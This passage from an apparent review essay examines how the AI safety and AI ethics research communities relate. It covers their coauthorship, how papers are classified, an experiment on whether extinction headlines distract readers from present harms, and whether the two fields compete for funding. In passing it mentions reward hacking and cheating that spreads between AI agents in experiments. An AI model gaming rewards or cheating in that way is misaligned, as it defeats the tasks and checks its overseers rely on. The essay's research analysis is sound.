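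Ethics and safety researchers have many shared concerns to discuss. Both groups worry about opaque models and weak governance, although on governance, ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable for a system and safety researchers whether it will stay reliable. Both also doubt that tests of AI measure what people think they measure. This doubt appears in about three-quarters of the 163 papers, and the share is almost the same in each field.

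Engineering is largely missing from these exchanges. About one in five disengaged papers deals with making models robust against attacks and errors, but none of the 59 bridging papers does. Only six of the 163 papers consider how AI systems that are safe individually could fail as a group. Cheating that spreads between agents, as in Vaid's experiments, is one such failure and could matter at both horizons.

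Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. They searched for papers using 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and counted a paper as purely safety if it matched only safety terms. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among the purely safety and purely ethics authors in this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, substantially more than the half or so expected if they had teamed up at random.

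The 83.1% figure seems to leave out many people, however. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. Those percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration with an author of mixed work is excluded, and mixed authors made up 51% of the network. "Over four out of five collaborations" therefore describes specialists better than it describes everyone. This doesn't necessarily mean that half of all researchers work on both, since many mixed authors may only have used the other field's vocabulary.

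Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields is fragile, because 5% of papers account for over 85% of the links. In their network of authors, the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%, so almost all of this dependence on a few people comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The divide shows more clearly in the share of safety–ethics pairs that a chain of five collaborations can connect, which was 16.9% in the real network and 21.5% with random labels.

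The communities are clearly separate, though less completely than the headline numbers suggest. Some of this separation is harmless specialisation, but Silva and Oduro found a case where it probably does damage. Several papers presented as ethics research showed that safety measures, including filters for toxic language, can harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety, only eight mentioned race, so an engineer who read only safety papers could easily miss this serious side effect.

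### Most safety papers are not about late harms

The divide between safety and ethics is a poor proxy for the tension between present harms and long-term risks, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it "often a proxy" for that tension.

Silva and Oduro used a definition of safety that should have favoured late harms. It covered research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and it put ordinary reliability in a separate class. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the subjects they treated as catastrophic risk:

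| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Models that scheme or deceive | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

By contrast, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A red-teaming paper that helps a company block a jailbreak counts as safety research, though most of its benefit may come this year.

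The count of 28 is too low an estimate of all the research that could reduce late harms. Another 113 papers were about supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, and some interpretability researchers have loss of control in mind. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where researchers publish a lot of work on catastrophic risk. Still, the rise from 0.5% to 6.4% was not a boom in papers about extinction.

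Studies also define "safety" differently. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, but Silva and Oduro agreed with that label for only 27.3% of them. They put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had used a much broader definition. The two pairs agreed on ethics papers 81% of the time.

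All three studies therefore measure the distance between communities, not between work on early harms and work on late ones. To measure the latter, someone would have to record which harm each paper addresses, when that harm could occur and what causes it. Two papers on reward hacking, one about faulty code and one about loss of control, might be close by that measure.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

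*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of competition for attention. It reports three online experiments run in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

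Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have dropped. The table gives the changes relative to the control group. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

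| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
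| Same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically convincing. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A repeat of that fall would have been decent evidence of distraction, but the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. In June, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

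In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This wording fits the data better than the unqualified "do not distract" in the article's title.

The experiments have serious limits as a test of the charge. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million has to choose what to fund. Participants also saw only five headlines, in one sitting. In September 2026, people saw such warnings day after day during what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described as an online panic. Nobody knows whether long exposure has the same effect.

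The two kinds of risk may also compete for news coverage. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring program, readers never learn about the program. Comparing the existential group with a group that read nothing can't measure that loss, though comparing it with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer.

That last group could also help show whether stories about present harms make people less worried about extinction. The article reports only the effects of the existential headlines. The reverse effect is worth testing because some people who fear extinction say that quarrels over bias have made American politicians hostile to anything called "safety".

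### After the warnings of 2023

Events in 2023 allow a rougher test outside the laboratory. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced models. In May, many leading researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen afterwards.

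Politicians did not lose interest in AI's more immediate risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as advanced models. Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The Bletchley summit's focus on catastrophic risks is evidence to the contrary. All this evidence is limited, because nobody knows what politicians would have done if catastrophic risks had received less attention. Bills are also easy to introduce, and few become law.

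Google searches show mostly the same pattern. People searched for "algorithmic bias" and for most of the best-known AI ethics organisations at least as often after the spring as before it. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 separated interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with falls of 0.3 in searches for "copyright" and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

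Those estimates hold only if no hidden influence affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely when a single news story can set off many searches at once. The result for copyright means little in any case, because most people who search for that word aren't thinking about AI.

Prominent critics of present-day AI also gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the surge. But some of them were in the news because they were arguing against the talk of extinction. They may have gained followers from that dispute without anyone paying more attention to problems such as biased scoring systems.

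Environmental politics offers a looser comparison. Air pollution kills people now, while many of the worst effects of climate change lie ahead. Worry about climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning up their air. But most had begun before climate change became a major concern, so the two issues competed less than they might have. By contrast, the public became aware of AI's present and future risks at almost the same time, and many people care about only one kind.

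The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said it was wrong. He thinks distraction has not occurred among individuals or in politics. In politics, the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 order, despite being unwilling to work together.

The charge now looks wrong for ordinary readers, at least after short exposure. The evidence is much weaker for editors and legislators, who have a fixed number of pages or hearings. Researchers could improve it by counting the stories and hearings each subject received before and after the surges of 2023 and 2026.

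### Whether the money comes from the same place

Grants are the most direct evidence about money, and the early ones don't support the charge. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000.

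A few successful organisations can't represent a whole field, and these records would not show smaller groups that lost support. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so awards made in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the warnings. Still, the awards make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely.

Two causes compete for money only if some donor might have funded either one. The $336 million that Loi and colleagues cite is evidence that AI safety received a large sum, but not that any of it would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. For example, a donor who gives to AI safety because of the risk of extinction might have chosen pandemic prevention instead.

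Competition is more plausible where one organisation pays for both kinds of work. A government department has one budget for AI, a company has a limited number of safety staff, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. Even there, competition is hard to prove. If the British government had not paid for its frontier AI taskforce, it might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI rather than on the regulators who handle present harms.

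Conference papers are the only shared pool with good figures over time. Safety's share of accepted papers rose by almost six percentage points between 2020 and 2025. Ethics' share began at about 5% and stayed at 5–7%, while the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, according to Silva and Oduro. Most of safety's gain must therefore have come from the rest of machine learning.

The share of ethics papers at the large technical conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025, which is a slight sign of competition. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not become so popular with students and employers, but we can't tell from the counts what the new safety researchers would have worked on otherwise.

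Even a small diversion of funding could hurt work on present harms. Suppose funding for work on extinction grows by $100 million, and 5% of the increase comes from donors who would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. If that work had a budget of $50 million, it would lose a tenth of its income. A researcher comparing total grants could easily overlook a shift of $5 million, even if it forced some organisations to dismiss staff.

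Later researchers have not filled this gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study and listed its influence on the divide as an open question. Swoboda and colleagues examined the logic of the charge, not budgets. So there is no good evidence that work on extinction has taken money from work on present harms, but there is too little evidence to rule it out. To test this properly, researchers would need to follow funders that support both kinds of work and record what they cut when they expanded one. They would also need to ask rejected applicants what reason they were given, since a funder's published grants don't include the applications it turned down.
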